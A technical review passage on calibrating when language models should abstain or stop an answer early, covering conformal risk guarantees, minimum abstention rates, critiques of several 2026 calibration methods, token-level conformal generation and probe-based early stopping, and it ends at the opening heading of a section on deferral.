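Suppose a hospital collects 1,000 patients' questions at random. A language model answers each one, a program scores the answers, and doctors mark them as right or wrong. Together these steps form one function that turns a question into a score and a loss. If the questions are i.i.d., the 1,000 pairs of score and loss are too, because applying the same function to i.i.d. inputs gives i.i.d. outputs. The tokens within an answer depend on one another, but calibration doesn't require them to be independent, just as calibrating an image classifier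 doesn't require independent pixels.

Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, treat a mathematics problem and the model's complete output as one unit. They prove that exchangeable problems give exchangeable units, however long the outputs are and however their tokens depend on one another. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, prove this for a model that always gives the same answer to the same question.

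### The claim that text breaks exchangeability

Some researchers dispute that the guarantees hold. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025) write in *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* that conformal prediction requires exchangeability, which autoregressive text violates. The survey *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) makes the same claim about recursive generation, and *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) lists language generation among the tasks where the i.i.d. assumption does not hold.

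Some methods treat each token as an example. They build a set of likely next tokens at every position and calibrate it on tokens from other texts. But the tokens of one answer are not exchangeable, since opening words differ from closing words and one odd word affects the words after it. A test on complete answers uses only one score and one loss from each prompt, so its guarantee doesn't require the tokens within an answer to be exchangeable.

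Akter and colleagues' own method also assumes i.i.d. calibration examples. It scores an answer by its information lift, which compares the model with a cruder baseline that they call a skeleton, such as a model of word frequencies. The lift of a token y is

log P(y | x) − log S(y),

where P is the language model's probability and S the baseline's. In their example, the gene name "BRCA1" has a probability of 0.10 under the model and 0.01 under the baseline, so its lift is ln 10, or 2.3. A word like "the" has a lift near zero. The method raises negative lifts to zero, caps large ones at 12 and averages them over the answer. The system answers if the average is above a threshold.

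The way Akter and colleagues choose that threshold doesn't support their claim that the selective risk stays below the target with probability 1 − δ. Their main theorem bounds the average lift, which is not an error rate. The printed algorithm computes the threshold from the mean and spread of the calibration lifts, without using any labels for which answers are correct. It would therefore return the same threshold for a model that is always wrong as for one that is always right, if their lifts had the same mean and spread. It also lists the target risk as an input but never uses it, so it would return the same threshold for a 2% target as for a 20% target.

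Lift may still be a useful score. Akter and colleagues report 77% coverage at 2% risk across eight datasets, and anyone could calibrate lift with an ordinary binomial test on answers graded for correctness. But a confidently invented drug name would also have a high lift, because the model gives it a much higher probability than the baseline does.

### Sampled answers

If the model samples its answers, its answer to the same question can be right on one run and wrong on another. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, handle this by writing the answer as a function of the question and a random input ξ, which stands for the random draws made while generating it. If every question gets its own independent draws from the same procedure, the question and its ξ together form one i.i.d. example. The selective risk is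 then an average over both questions and draws.

The same reasoning applies to scores that need several samples, such as semantic entropy. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) proves that if the prompts are exchangeable and the model draws a batch of independent samples for each prompt, the prompt-batch pairs are also exchangeable.

The guarantee requires the procedure to stay fixed, including the temperature, prompt, token limit and number of attempts. Suppose half of 1,000 questions are easy, and the model's answers to them always pass the threshold but are wrong 1% of the time. On the hard questions, only 2% of answers pass, and all of those are wrong. With one attempt per question, the system releases 510 answers, of which 15 (2.9%) are wrong. If it retries each rejected question until an answer passes, up to 20 attempts in total, about a third of the hard questions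 eventually produce a passing answer. The system then releases about 666 answers, of which 171 (26%) are wrong, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed. To get a valid guarantee, the hospital would have to calibrate the whole procedure, including retries.

Sampling more answers to the same prompt doesn't enlarge the calibration set. Certifying an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 independent answers, all correct. Ten answers to each of six questions make 60, but if the model gives much the same answer to a question every time, they count as only six independent answers. Even if all six are correct, they can only certify an error rate of at most 39% at the same confidence.

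Prompts can depend on one another too. *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) assumes only that the prompts are i.i.d. and that one can sample from the model, and it explicitly excludes conversations in which one prompt follows from the last. Each whole conversation could be treated as one example instead, but a hundred conversations would then count as a hundred examples, however many turns they contain.

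### The minimum abstention rate

A valid guarantee may still require a lot of abstention, and simple arithmetic gives the least that any method can manage. Let φ be the coverage, R the selective risk and w the average loss the withheld answers would have caused. The base risk is the average over both groups:

μ = φR + (1 − φ)w.

If R is at most α and w is above α, rearranging gives

1 − φ ≥ (μ − α) / (w − α).

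At worst, all the withheld answers are wrong, so w is at most 1. When μ is above α, every method must therefore abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the inputs.

Kotte gives the example of a model with 72 billion parameters that picks out names in news text. Its base risk is 0.24, so it must abstain on at least 15.6% of the texts (0.14/0.90) to meet a target of 0.10. If each answer is either right or wrong, that base risk means 240 errors in 1,000 answers. Withholding 156 of the wrong answers leaves 84 errors in 844 answers, just under 10%. The 3-billion-parameter version has a base risk of 0.42 and must abstain on at least 35.6%.

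The only way to lower this minimum is to change the answers, for example by using a better model or deleting false claims. Changing the confidence score or calibration method, or adding more data, does not lower it.

Most systems will have to abstain more often than the minimum, because they also withhold correct answers. If only half the withheld answers are wrong, w is 0.5 and the abstention rate in the example rises to 0.14/0.40, or 35%.

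Partial losses can also make the minimum impossible to reach. In the task with names, the loss is 1 minus the F1 score, which accounts for both names the model missed and names it wrongly added. If every text had a loss of exactly 0.24, no choice of texts would bring the average down to 0.10, even with a perfect ranking. Kotte proves that a perfect ranking reaches the minimum only if enough answers have the highest possible loss.

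### Kotte's 716 configurations

In a 2026 preprint, Kotte tested how often certification succeeds in practice. He ran six open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on eight datasets. He used up to six confidence scores and four risk targets from 5% to 20%, which gave 716 configurations. He set δ to 10%. The table gives the base risk averaged over the five smaller models, and the minimum abstention rate for a 10% risk target.

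| Dataset | Task | Base risk | Minimum abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | finding names | 0.356 | 28.4% |
| Few-NERD | finding names | 0.540 | 48.9% |
| WNUT-17 | finding names | 0.480 | 42.2% |
| TriviaQA | short answers | 0.441 | 37.9% |
| NQ Open | short answers | 0.804 | 78.2% |
| MMLU, science | multiple choice | 0.516 | 46.2% |
| MMLU, humanities | multiple choice | 0.333 | 25.9% |
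| JSON extraction | filling in fields | 0.033 | 0% |

The binomial test applies only to right-or-wrong answers, so Kotte used three bounds that work for any loss between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's bound adds a margin to the observed risk, and the margin depends only on δ and the number of accepted answers. The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the variance of the losses and is tighter when they vary little. The third bound works like a series of bets that the losses will be below the target. The bettor starts with 1 unit, and a threshold passes if the bettor's money reaches 1/δ, here 10 units. If the true risk is at or above the target, the probability of reaching that amount is at most δ.

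Hoeffding's bound certified 51 of the 716 configurations, Bernstein's 72 and the betting bound 80. Most of these were configurations where abstaining was hardly necessary. Of the 88 configurations with the least variable losses, the three bounds certified 47, 65 and 72, respectively. Of the other 628, they certified 4, 7 and 8. On JSON extraction, the models could meet the target while answering everything.

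Kotte explains the low numbers by the base risk, which was above 10% on seven of the eight datasets. This can't be the whole explanation, because a system that must abstain on at least 28% of inputs could still answer up to 72% of them. The scores were also poor. Outside JSON extraction, the two scores based on token probabilities had average AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.62, little better than chance, while self-consistency ranged from 0.60 to 0.82.

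Kotte's strictest-first search, which can start with as few as 20 accepted answers, probably also prevented some certificates. With a 10% target and δ = 10%, his formulas require the following numbers of accepted answers even if none has an error.

| Bound | Accepted answers needed |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 150 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 71 |
| Betting | 49 |
| Binomial, for comparison | 22 |

A first threshold that accepts only 30 answers therefore ends the search under all three of Kotte's bounds. Starting with a threshold that accepts a few hundred answers would avoid this.

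Kotte's test results also suggest that the bounds were stricter than necessary. Over five random splits of the data, the risk at the certified thresholds exceeded its target in 1 of 261 cases with Hoeffding's bound, 1 of 361 with Bernstein's and 1 of 409 with the betting bound, although δ allowed this in 10% of cases. Combining several scores into one raised the AUROC by only 0.004 on average and certified nothing that a single score had not already certified.

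With a looser target of 40%, the best bound certified more combinations of model, dataset and score: 28% for finding names, 13% for short answers and 19% for multiple choice. Few people would accept a 40% error rate from a medical assistant. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, and the base risk falls as models improve. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the base risk averaged 49% with 3 billion parameters and 36% with 14 billion.

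### What a guarantee averages over

Two methods can both promise "at most 10% errors" and mean different things.

| The limit holds | What a 10% limit still allows |
|---|---|
| on average over calibration sets | a risk of 5% with four calibration sets in five, and 30% with the fifth |
| with probability 1 − δ | any risk at all with a share δ of the calibration sets |
| within each group | a higher risk for some questions inside a group |
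| for the single question | nothing above 10%, but no method here provides it |

If a hospital calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for months, a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set is more useful than one that holds only on average. The average risk across calibration sets can be acceptable even when the hospital's own set produces a threshold that is too risky. The 1 − δ guarantee usually requires more graded answers.

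Calibration methods of this kind cannot guarantee that the answer to a particular question has at most a 10% chance of being wrong. The calibration set normally does not include that question, and the methods assume nothing about how its error rate relates to that of similar questions. The error rate could be estimated by sampling and marking dozens of answers to the question, but marking them requires already knowing the correct answer.

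The meaning of a risk guarantee also depends on its denominator. Chen and Li limit wrong answers as a share of all questions, not only of those answered, so abstentions count as harmless. Their method calibrates on 300 problems. The uncertainty score is the average of −log p over the tenth of the answer's tokens with the lowest probability p. With a target of 6.5%, the threshold is the 19th-lowest uncertainty among the wrong calibration answers. The system releases only answers below it, so at most 18 wrong calibration answers pass. If a new question is exchangeable with the calibration problems, the probability that the system releases a wrong answer to it is at most 19/301, or 6.3%, averaged over calibration sets.

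This limit is easier to guarantee than a limit on selective risk, because loosening the threshold never reduces the number of wrong answers. It can reduce selective risk, as in the table of ten medical questions. But the easier guarantee is also much weaker. On Omni-MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, Chen and Li's method cut the share of problems that Qwen3 8B answered incorrectly from 30.3% to 5.8%, with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per problem. The model released answers to only 22.5% of the problems, so about 26% of the released answers were wrong.

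Chen and Li also tried to certify selective risk on Omni-MATH with Learn then Test, which tests thresholds from a preset list. Only 3 of 72 attempts with the same score succeeded, all at a 30% risk limit.

### Four calibration methods from 2026

The guarantees claimed for several new methods are stronger than their proofs support. Most of the gaps come from the search for a threshold, and none come from dependence between tokens.

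Dong and Shinnou's confidence-interval calibration is the simplest of these methods. The user lists the thresholds in advance, applies the Bonferroni correction and uses the loosest threshold that passes. The guarantee then holds with probability 1 − δ if the examples are i.i.d. Dong and Shinnou state the result for exchangeable examples, but their proof uses independence.

Unlike the theorem, the paper's printed algorithm tests every calibration score as a candidate threshold with the full δ and keeps the loosest one that passes. Without the correction for multiple tests, the guarantee no longer follows, so anyone using the method should follow the theorem instead.

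In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) aim to make the limit hold within groups of questions. The user arranges the questions in a tree, for example with all questions at the top, then subjects, then difficulty levels within each subject. Each group gets its own threshold, tested at δ divided by the number of groups. With a 10% limit, δ = 5% and five groups, each group needs at least 44 accepted answers, even if none contains an error, compared with 29 for a single test.

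A new question goes first to its most specific group. If that group's threshold rejects the answer, the next larger group's threshold can still accept it. The larger group therefore receives the questions left over from the smaller ones. These questions are harder than average, and Salem and colleagues calibrate the larger group's threshold on questions like these. They prove their guarantee for a version that uses separate data for each level of the tree. The default version reuses the same data across levels, which adds an error term that they measured at under 1 percentage point on average but 34 points in the worst case.

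Even the version with separate data has a gap in its guarantee. Salem and colleagues divide δ among the groups but not among the 100 thresholds they try in each group, and they then use the loosest threshold that passes.

Letting a larger group's threshold accept answers that the smaller group's threshold rejected also weakens the guarantee for the smaller group. Suppose the threshold for rashes accepts 50 answers, 5 of them wrong. The general threshold then accepts another 50 answers about rashes, 20 of them wrong, and 200 about sore throats, 5 of them wrong. Both thresholds meet a 10% error limit, since 25 of the 250 answers the general one accepts are wrong. But of the 100 released answers about rashes, 25 are wrong. Abstaining whenever the smaller group's threshold rejects an answer would prevent this but lower coverage.

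Coverage is already low. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Salem and colleagues saw no violations in 500 resamplings with two of their three models, but the group thresholds reduced coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points compared with a single threshold. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 4B abstained on every question.

In Xu and colleagues' conformal abstention, the user chooses what share of questions to answer instead of how many errors to accept. To answer half of them, the system sets its uncertainty threshold at roughly the median for the calibration answers, which don't need to be graded for correctness. If the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, the probability that the system answers it is guaranteed to be at least 50% and only slightly more.

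The second guarantee concerns the answers' correctness and starts from Bayes' rule:

P(right | answered) = P(answered | right) · P(right) / P(answered).

Xu and colleagues estimate P(right) as the share of calibration answers that were right, and treat this estimate as the model's true accuracy. But a model that is right 55% of the time gets 60 or more out of 100 answers right in about 18% of calibration sets, and the resulting guarantee is then too strong. A valid version would need to use a lower confidence limit on the accuracy. In their tests on six datasets, 75% of the released answers were right on average, so the method can limit how many answers are released but isn't suited to meeting a strict risk target.

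*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) corrects an earlier method called LEC (linear expectation constraints). LEC takes the loosest threshold at which the number of errors plus one is at most α times the number of accepted answers. It was meant to control selective risk on average over calibration sets, but Wang and colleagues constructed an i.i.d. example with 25 calibration cases and a 20% target where the average risk is 20.8%. The excess again comes from the search for a threshold. As the threshold loosens, each accepted right answer makes the condition easier to meet and each wrong one makes it harder, so the condition can fail and then hold again. LEC picks the last threshold where it holds, even if it holds there by chance.

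Their own method first uses separate data to certify a strict threshold, called the anchor, and then loosens it by a limited number of places in the ranking. Suppose the anchor accepts 60% of the questions with a 5% error rate, and the target error rate is 20%. With 1,000 further calibration examples, the system may go at most 112 places beyond the anchor, which adds about 11.2% of the questions. Even if all the extra answers were wrong, the system would answer 71.2% of all questions and get 14.2% of all questions wrong, so the selective risk would be just under 20%.

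Planning for this worst case lowers coverage more than necessary. With a 20% risk target, Qwen2.5 32B answered 77.5% of the questions in the multiple-choice set CommonsenseQA, and 7.8% of its answers were wrong. On TriviaQA, the only one of the three test sets with free-text answers, two of the four models answered less than 6% of the questions. Wang and colleagues also tested Learn then Test, which controls the risk of the chosen threshold with probability 1 − δ instead of the average risk over calibration sets. Models answered more questions with Learn then Test than with Wang and colleagues' method in 51 of 60 comparisons.

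## Can errors be controlled while the answer is still being written?

If a test works only on complete answers, the model must finish writing a bad answer before it can be withheld. This wastes computation, and *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that wrong chains of reasoning tend to be longer than right ones, which increases the waste. Guaranteeing each token separately would allow earlier action, but such guarantees give only a very weak guarantee for a long answer as a whole. Stopping an answer that is going wrong is more promising, and it can be done with the same tests that are used on complete answers.

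### Adding up token errors

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the probability that all 200 tokens of an answer are right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

The tokens of an answer depend on one another, so the true share of error-free answers could be much higher or lower than an estimate that assumes independence. If all the errors fall in the same 1% of answers, the other 99% contain none. If every 200-token answer has exactly two errors in random places, each token still has a 1% chance of being wrong, but no answer is free of errors.

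The union bound doesn't require independence. It adds up the tokens' error probabilities, so for 200 tokens with a 1% error probability each, the upper limit on the chance of any error is 200%. This is uninformative because no probability exceeds 100%. For the bound to limit the chance of any error to 5%, each token could have an error probability of at most 0.025%.

It is also unclear what counts as a wrong token. In the false claim "Antibiotics shorten the illness", no single word is wrong. A correct diagnosis can begin with "Glandular" or "Infectious", so a token can differ from the reference answer without being wrong.

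### Sets of next tokens

Token-level conformal methods avoid this problem by using a reference text as the standard. At each position they keep every token whose score passes a threshold, chosen so that the set contains the next token of the reference text with, say, 99% probability. This guarantee applies to a single token, assuming the text before it is the reference text. It doesn't limit the chance that the token the model picks from the set is wrong.

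*Conformal Autoregressive Generation* (Deutschmann, Alberts and Rodríguez Martínez, 2024) extends the idea to whole sequences. It starts from beam search, which repeatedly extends several candidate sequences by one token each and keeps the best results.

The simpler method runs an ordinary beam search and then drops the candidates that score below a conformal threshold, so the final set can contain the right sequence only if the beam did. For a model that predicts the products of chemical reactions, a beam of five candidates contained the right product 64% of the time. Even with a 99% guarantee of keeping the right product in those cases, the overall guarantee was only 62.5%.

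Their other method lets the number of candidates vary. With a 1% error allowance per step, it works as follows:

1. Collect calibration examples, each consisting of an input and its one correct output.
2. Score the first token of every correct output, set a threshold that excludes the lowest-scoring 1%, and discard those examples.
3. Score the first two tokens of the remaining outputs, exclude the lowest 1% again, and continue in this way up to a maximum length.
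4. For a new input, keep every partial sequence that passes the threshold at each step.

The correct output for a new input passes all L thresholds with probability at least 0.99ᴸ. This holds even though the tokens depend on one another, because each threshold is set using examples that passed all the earlier ones. For 200 tokens, the guaranteed probability is only 13%, which is hardly useful. Raising it to 95% would require at most a 0.026% chance of rejecting the correct output at each step, and the first threshold couldn't exclude anything without about 3,900 calibration examples.

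Deutschmann and colleagues tested this method on two tasks with one correct output each.

| Task | Maximum length | Level per step | Guarantee | Observed | Average number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | 5 tokens | 95% | 77.4% | 82.3% | 1.8 |
| Adding two numbers | 5 tokens | 99% | 95.1% | 96.1% | 10.4 |
| Chemical reactions | 50 tokens | 99% | 60.5% | 69.3% | 4.1 |
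| Chemical reactions | 50 tokens | 99.5% | 77.8% | 80.6% | 47 |

The guarantees held, but for the reactions, raising the guarantee from 60.5% to 77.8% made the sets about eleven times larger, and many then had more than 100 candidates. In the addition task, coverage also varied with answer length, since the guarantee is an average over all lengths.

A chemist may be able to test several candidate products, but a patient can't do much with 47 diagnoses. Deutschmann and colleagues consider their methods better suited to scientific prediction than to ordinary language. *CoVeR* (2025) also criticises such guarantees because they weaken as sequences get longer, and adds that beam search can discard an unusual but correct sequence early.

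### Prefixes the model wrote itself

This method sets its thresholds using prefixes of correct outputs, but a chatbot continues whatever it has already written. Suppose the patient with the sore throat has glandular fever. During calibration, the model is given the prefix "Glandular" and assigns a high probability to the correct next token, "fever". In use, the model may have written "Viral" instead. No next token can then produce the reference answer, so a guarantee about the next token of that answer no longer applies. The calibration set contains no such prefixes, and errors may be much more common after them.

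Deutschmann and colleagues' guarantee holds because their method keeps every sequence that passes the thresholds. The correct output therefore only has to pass the thresholds along its own prefixes, as in calibration. If a system instead picks one token from each set and continues from there, the guarantee fails at the first wrong choice.

A better way to judge an unfinished answer is to learn from prefixes the model wrote itself, each labeled by whether the finished answer was correct.

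### Stopping an answer that is going wrong

Davidov and colleagues do this by adding abstention to the model's vocabulary as an extra action that it can take before any token. Taking it ends the answer and triggers a fallback, such as a refusal or a handover to an expert. (Handing over part-way comes in the next section.) A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Abstaining earns a fixed reward r⊥, above 0 and at most 1, whenever it happens. With coverage φ and selective risk R, the average reward is

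J = φ(1 − R) + (1 − φ) · r⊥.

The abstention reward r⊥ plays the part of 1 − c in Chow's rule, where c is the penalty for abstaining.

The value of a prefix is the probability that the final answer will be right if the model continues without abstaining. This can differ from the probability that the result so far is right, because the model may later correct a mistake or spoil a correct result. Under the rule, the model abstains as soon as the value falls below r⊥.

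The full theory also includes a penalty, weighted by β, for deviating from a reference model. The description above sets β to zero, as Davidov and colleagues do in their experiments.

To estimate the value, they train a probe on the hidden state of the model's last layer. They let the model finish its answers, mark each answer as right or wrong, and give all its prefixes the same mark. Suppose the model reaches much the same prefix a hundred times and goes on to produce 30 right answers. The average training loss for an estimate v is then

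−0.3 · log v − 0.7 · log(1 − v),

which is smallest at v = 0.3, the value of the prefix. Davidov and colleagues prove that minimising the expected loss recovers the exact value if the probe is flexible enough to represent it.

The probe adds only about 10,000 parameters, so running it at every token takes almost no extra computation. Its inputs in use are the same kind of prefixes it was trained on, because the rule stops answers early without changing the text before that point. However, all 500 prefixes from a 500-token answer share one mark, so the training set is effectively smaller than the number of prefixes suggests.

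### What the theorems assume

Davidov and colleagues' theorems about the rule assume that the exact value of every prefix is known. Under this assumption, the rule's average reward is never lower than if the model always finished its answers or always abstained. If the model can reach a prefix with a value below r⊥, the average reward is higher than if it always finished, because the rule only replaces continuations worth less than r⊥ with r⊥.

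The rule is also at least as good as deciding from the prompt alone. It is at least as good as deciding after a fixed number of tokens if a prefix whose value has fallen below r⊥ can't recover by that point.

The rule's possible gain depends on how much one token can change the value. If that change is never more than L, stopping an answer part-way gains at most L, because the value was still at or above r⊥ one token earlier. Stopping before the first token gains at most r⊥. For example, if r⊥ is 0.4, L is 0.05, and the rule stops 10% of answers before they begin and 20% part-way, the average reward rises by at most 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.05.

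The last theorem has a much stronger conclusion, that no other way of writing and abstaining could give a higher average reward. It assumes that β is zero and that the model is already the best possible at answering without abstaining.

### When it is better to wait

An example shows how much the optimality theorem depends on that last condition. A prefix has a value of 0.3, and abstaining is worth 0.4. The next step, perhaps a check of an equation, will reveal whether the answer will succeed (probability 0.3) or fail (probability 0.7).

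| Decision | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Finish the answer whatever happens | 0.30 |
| Stop now | 0.40 |
| Wait one step, then stop only if the answer is failing | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58 |

The rule compares r⊥ with the value of finishing the answer no matter what. Here that value is 0.3 and r⊥ is 0.4, so the rule stops at once. The best decision compares r⊥ with the value of continuing while still being able to abstain later, which is 0.58, so stopping loses 0.18. Davidov and colleagues also derive this second condition, and they argue in their appendix that their rule always satisfies it, but that argument fails on this example.

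When they compare their rule with deciding at a fixed position, they do recognise what they call the "option value of waiting" and subtract a correction for answers that would have recovered. In the example, the correction is 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18, which is the amount the rule loses.

The optimality theorem assumes an optimal model, which rules out the example. Such a model would write only continuations that lead to success, so the prefix would have a value of 1 instead of 0.3. Davidov and colleagues prove that the value never changes along an optimal model's path. If answers are either right or wrong, the value is therefore 1 from the start for every question that has a right answer, and no new information appears while the model writes. The theorem is no reason to think the rule is optimal for a model that makes mistakes, although the comparison with always finishing applies to any model.

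The reward also does not account for computation. Abstaining earns the same reward after 1,000 tokens as after ten, so if the values are exact, letting the model finish before deciding never lowers the expected reward. The reason to stop early is therefore to save tokens. In the example, stopping at once is best only if the extra step carries a penalty of more than 0.18.

### Results on mathematics problems

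Davidov and colleagues tested the rule on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, with two small models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They compared it with three other methods, including a similar probe used only once. Each of these decided either from the prompt alone or after 100 tokens. The table gives the selective accuracy, the share of delivered answers that were right, when every method abstained on 90% of the problems. For each of the two decision points, it includes only the best of the three other methods.

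| Model | No abstention | Prompt alone | After 100 tokens | Stopping at any token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

Out of 1,000 problems, Phi-3 would solve 160 if it answered them all. With the rule, it answers 100 and gets 64 right, losing 96 correct solutions. Qwen2.5 keeps 91 of its 430 correct solutions under the same rule. A score that ranked every correct solution above every incorrect one could have reached the same accuracy by abstaining on 75% of the problems with Phi-3 and 53% with Qwen2.5, according to the earlier formula for the minimum abstention rate.

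Stopping early saved a lot of text. At 90% abstention, the rule stopped answers on average before 15% of their full length and saved 92–95% as many tokens as a probe that decided from the prompt. At 10% abstention, the savings fell to 63–86% of the probe's because the rule stopped answers later. None of the competing methods scored the finished answer, so the results don't show that stopping early selects better answers than a check at the end would.

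Harder problems left more room for improvement than GSM8K, a set of school problems that both models mostly solve. Abstaining on 10% of the GSM8K problems raised accuracy from 87–88% to 92%. A probe trained on one set also beat the competing methods on the other.

The same approach works for other kinds of errors. In a test with sentence openings that often lead to toxic text, the system delivered no toxic continuations once it abstained on 30% of the openings. The best competing method had to abstain on 60%. Another language model, Claude, judged which continuations were toxic.

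Both models in the mathematics tests date from 2024, and newer ones solve far more of these problems. A more lasting limitation is that Davidov and colleagues set a target for how often the model abstains rather than a limit on its errors. On new problems from the same set, the abstention rate was within about 1.2 percentage points of its target on average, but there was no guarantee for the 64% and 91% figures.

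### The lowest estimate as a score for the whole answer

The rule can have such a guarantee because it is equivalent to a threshold on complete answers. Here are the probe's estimates at four points in each of four made-up answers.

| Answer | Estimates | Lowest estimate | Result if finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.60 | right |
| B | 0.60, 0.35, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.35 | right |
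| C | 0.55, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.10 | wrong |
| D | 0.80, 0.70, 0.75, 0.70 | 0.70 | wrong |

With a threshold of 0.50, the system stops B and C at the second estimate and delivers A and D, the only answers whose lowest estimate is at least 0.50. For any threshold, the system delivers exactly the answers whose lowest estimate is at least that threshold, because it stops an answer when any estimate falls below it.

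The lowest estimate is a single number for each answer, so it can serve as an ordinary confidence score. Davidov and colleagues set the abstention rate by choosing the threshold from the lowest estimates in a sample of answers. The score should also allow a limit on selective risk, although this is an inference from the earlier tests and not a result in their paper. The model would finish its answer to every calibration question, and people would mark each answer. Learn then Test could choose a threshold on the lowest estimate, as for any other score, provided that the probe's training data were separate from the calibration data.

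In use, the system stops at the first estimate below the chosen threshold. Later estimates are unnecessary because one low estimate is enough to reject the answer. The selective risk stays within its limit with probability 1 − δ, under the same conditions as before. A system that starts again after stopping an answer therefore needs its own calibration.

During calibration, the model can also stop writing an answer once the estimate falls below the loosest candidate threshold. Every candidate threshold would reject that answer, so nobody has to grade it.

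Suppose 2,000 calibration problems give the same rates as Qwen2.5 on OlympiadBench, so that 200 answers pass a threshold fixed in advance and 18 of them are wrong. The observed risk is 9%, and the binomial bound shows with 95% confidence that the true risk is at most about 13%. People would have to mark only those 200 answers.

Using the lowest estimate as the score makes long answers more likely to be rejected by mistake, because a dip at any one token is enough to reject an answer. If random noise pushes the estimate below the threshold at one token in a thousand, independently, it will stop 4% of good answers with 40 tokens and 33% of those with 400. Averaging neighbouring estimates would reduce this noise, but the system would react more slowly to a real mistake.

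Answer B shows another drawback of early stopping. Its last estimate is 0.90, so a check at the end would have released it. A threshold that starts low and rises as the answer grows would allow for such recoveries. If the threshold's shape is fixed and the user only moves it up or down, the same argument applies to the smallest gap between the estimate and that shape.

### Limiting false alarms

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of stopping rule but limits a different error. Its monitor raises an alarm at the first step whose score falls below a threshold, which is set using complete answers marked right or wrong. One version limits the false alarm rate, which is the share of right answers that the monitor interrupts, and another limits the missed detection rate, which is the share of wrong answers that it lets through.

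These limits are easier to calibrate than selective risk, because a higher threshold can only raise the false alarm rate and lower the missed detection rate.

A limit on false alarms leaves the selective risk open, however. In a test on mathematics problems, the small model Mistral 7B solved 26%. With a false alarm limit of 30%, a monitor that used a separate model to score each step caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions. One that used the lowest token probability in each step caught about 50%. If each interrupted the full 30% of right solutions and caught exactly 90% or 50% of the wrong ones, 1,000 problems would give these results:

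| Score | Right answers delivered | Wrong answers delivered | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scoring model | 182 | 74 | 29% |
| Lowest token probability | 182 | 370 | 67% |

Both monitors meet the same limit, although one delivers twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

*E-valuator* (2025) uses a sequential test instead of a fixed threshold on the score. At each step, it divides the probability of seeing the scores so far if the answer is wrong by the probability of seeing them if it is right. For a 5% false alarm limit, it stops when this ratio reaches 20. If the ratio is exact, a right answer has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however many steps it has. The betting bound relies on the same reasoning.

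In practice, classifiers trained on earlier answers have to estimate the ratio, and estimation errors can break the guarantee. In the test with Mistral, Schirmer and colleagues found that this version exceeded its limits of 5% and 10%. A second version of *E-valuator* avoids the problem. It records the highest ratio that each correct calibration answer reaches and uses those values to set the stopping point. This version also reduces each sequence to its most extreme value. Schirmer and colleagues' simple threshold performed about as well as the sequential tests and caught wrong solutions earlier, after about half the text.

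### Stopping because the model is confident

Reasoning models can also stop early for the opposite reason, that they already have the answer. To get a provisional answer, the system ends the reasoning after some number of tokens and makes the model respond. Many methods stop early when this answer looks confident or stable. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) lists several whose stopping rules have no calibrated limit on risk.

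*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives its provisional answer when a confidence score passes an upper threshold and gives up when the score falls below a lower one. The lower threshold rises as the model uses up its tokens, so a model can start with low confidence but must become more confident to continue.

The lowest-estimate argument doesn't extend to the upper threshold, because answering early can change the answer, whereas giving up part-way only removes it. A model might have the wrong result after 500 tokens, the right one after 1,000 and a different wrong one after 2,000, so whether the delivered answer is right depends on the threshold. Calibration therefore requires someone to mark the provisional answer at every point where the system might stop, not just the finished answer. Each question then has one loss for every threshold, and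 the thresholds can be compared with Learn then Test as usual.

Wang and colleagues use a simpler test that assumes the risk changes in only one direction as the threshold rises. For the upper threshold, the risk is the share of all questions on which the system stops confidently with a wrong answer. As with Chen and Li's limit, dividing by all questions makes this figure smaller than the selective risk. For the lower threshold, the loss is the share of the remaining steps, including the current one, at which the model would have had the right answer. The loss is therefore larger when the system gives up just before the model reaches a right answer it would have kept than when it misses one the model would soon have abandoned.

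They tested this with Qwen3 8B on about 1,000 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, using 50 problems at a time for calibration. When they chose thresholds by the observed risk alone, the risk on the other problems often exceeded its target, especially for the lower threshold. When they added a margin for chance, the risk consistently stayed below its target. The lower threshold saved the most computation when the model couldn't solve at least half the problems. Its confidence on those problems rarely reached the upper threshold, so without the lower one it would have used its whole budget.

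The two thresholds affect each other, since a problem stopped by one can't be stopped by the other. Testing every pair would account for this, but Wang and colleagues choose the upper threshold first and then the lower one, which is less rigorous. Their limit for the upper threshold can fail if the lower one stops a larger share of the solvable problems than of the unsolvable ones. They consider this unlikely unless the problems the system is used on differ greatly from those used for calibration.

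## How does deferral work when the output is a text?

A system can defer to an expert instead of withholding a bad answer. The expert can write the entire answer, finish one that the model has started, or supply individual tokens.

### Handing over the whole answer

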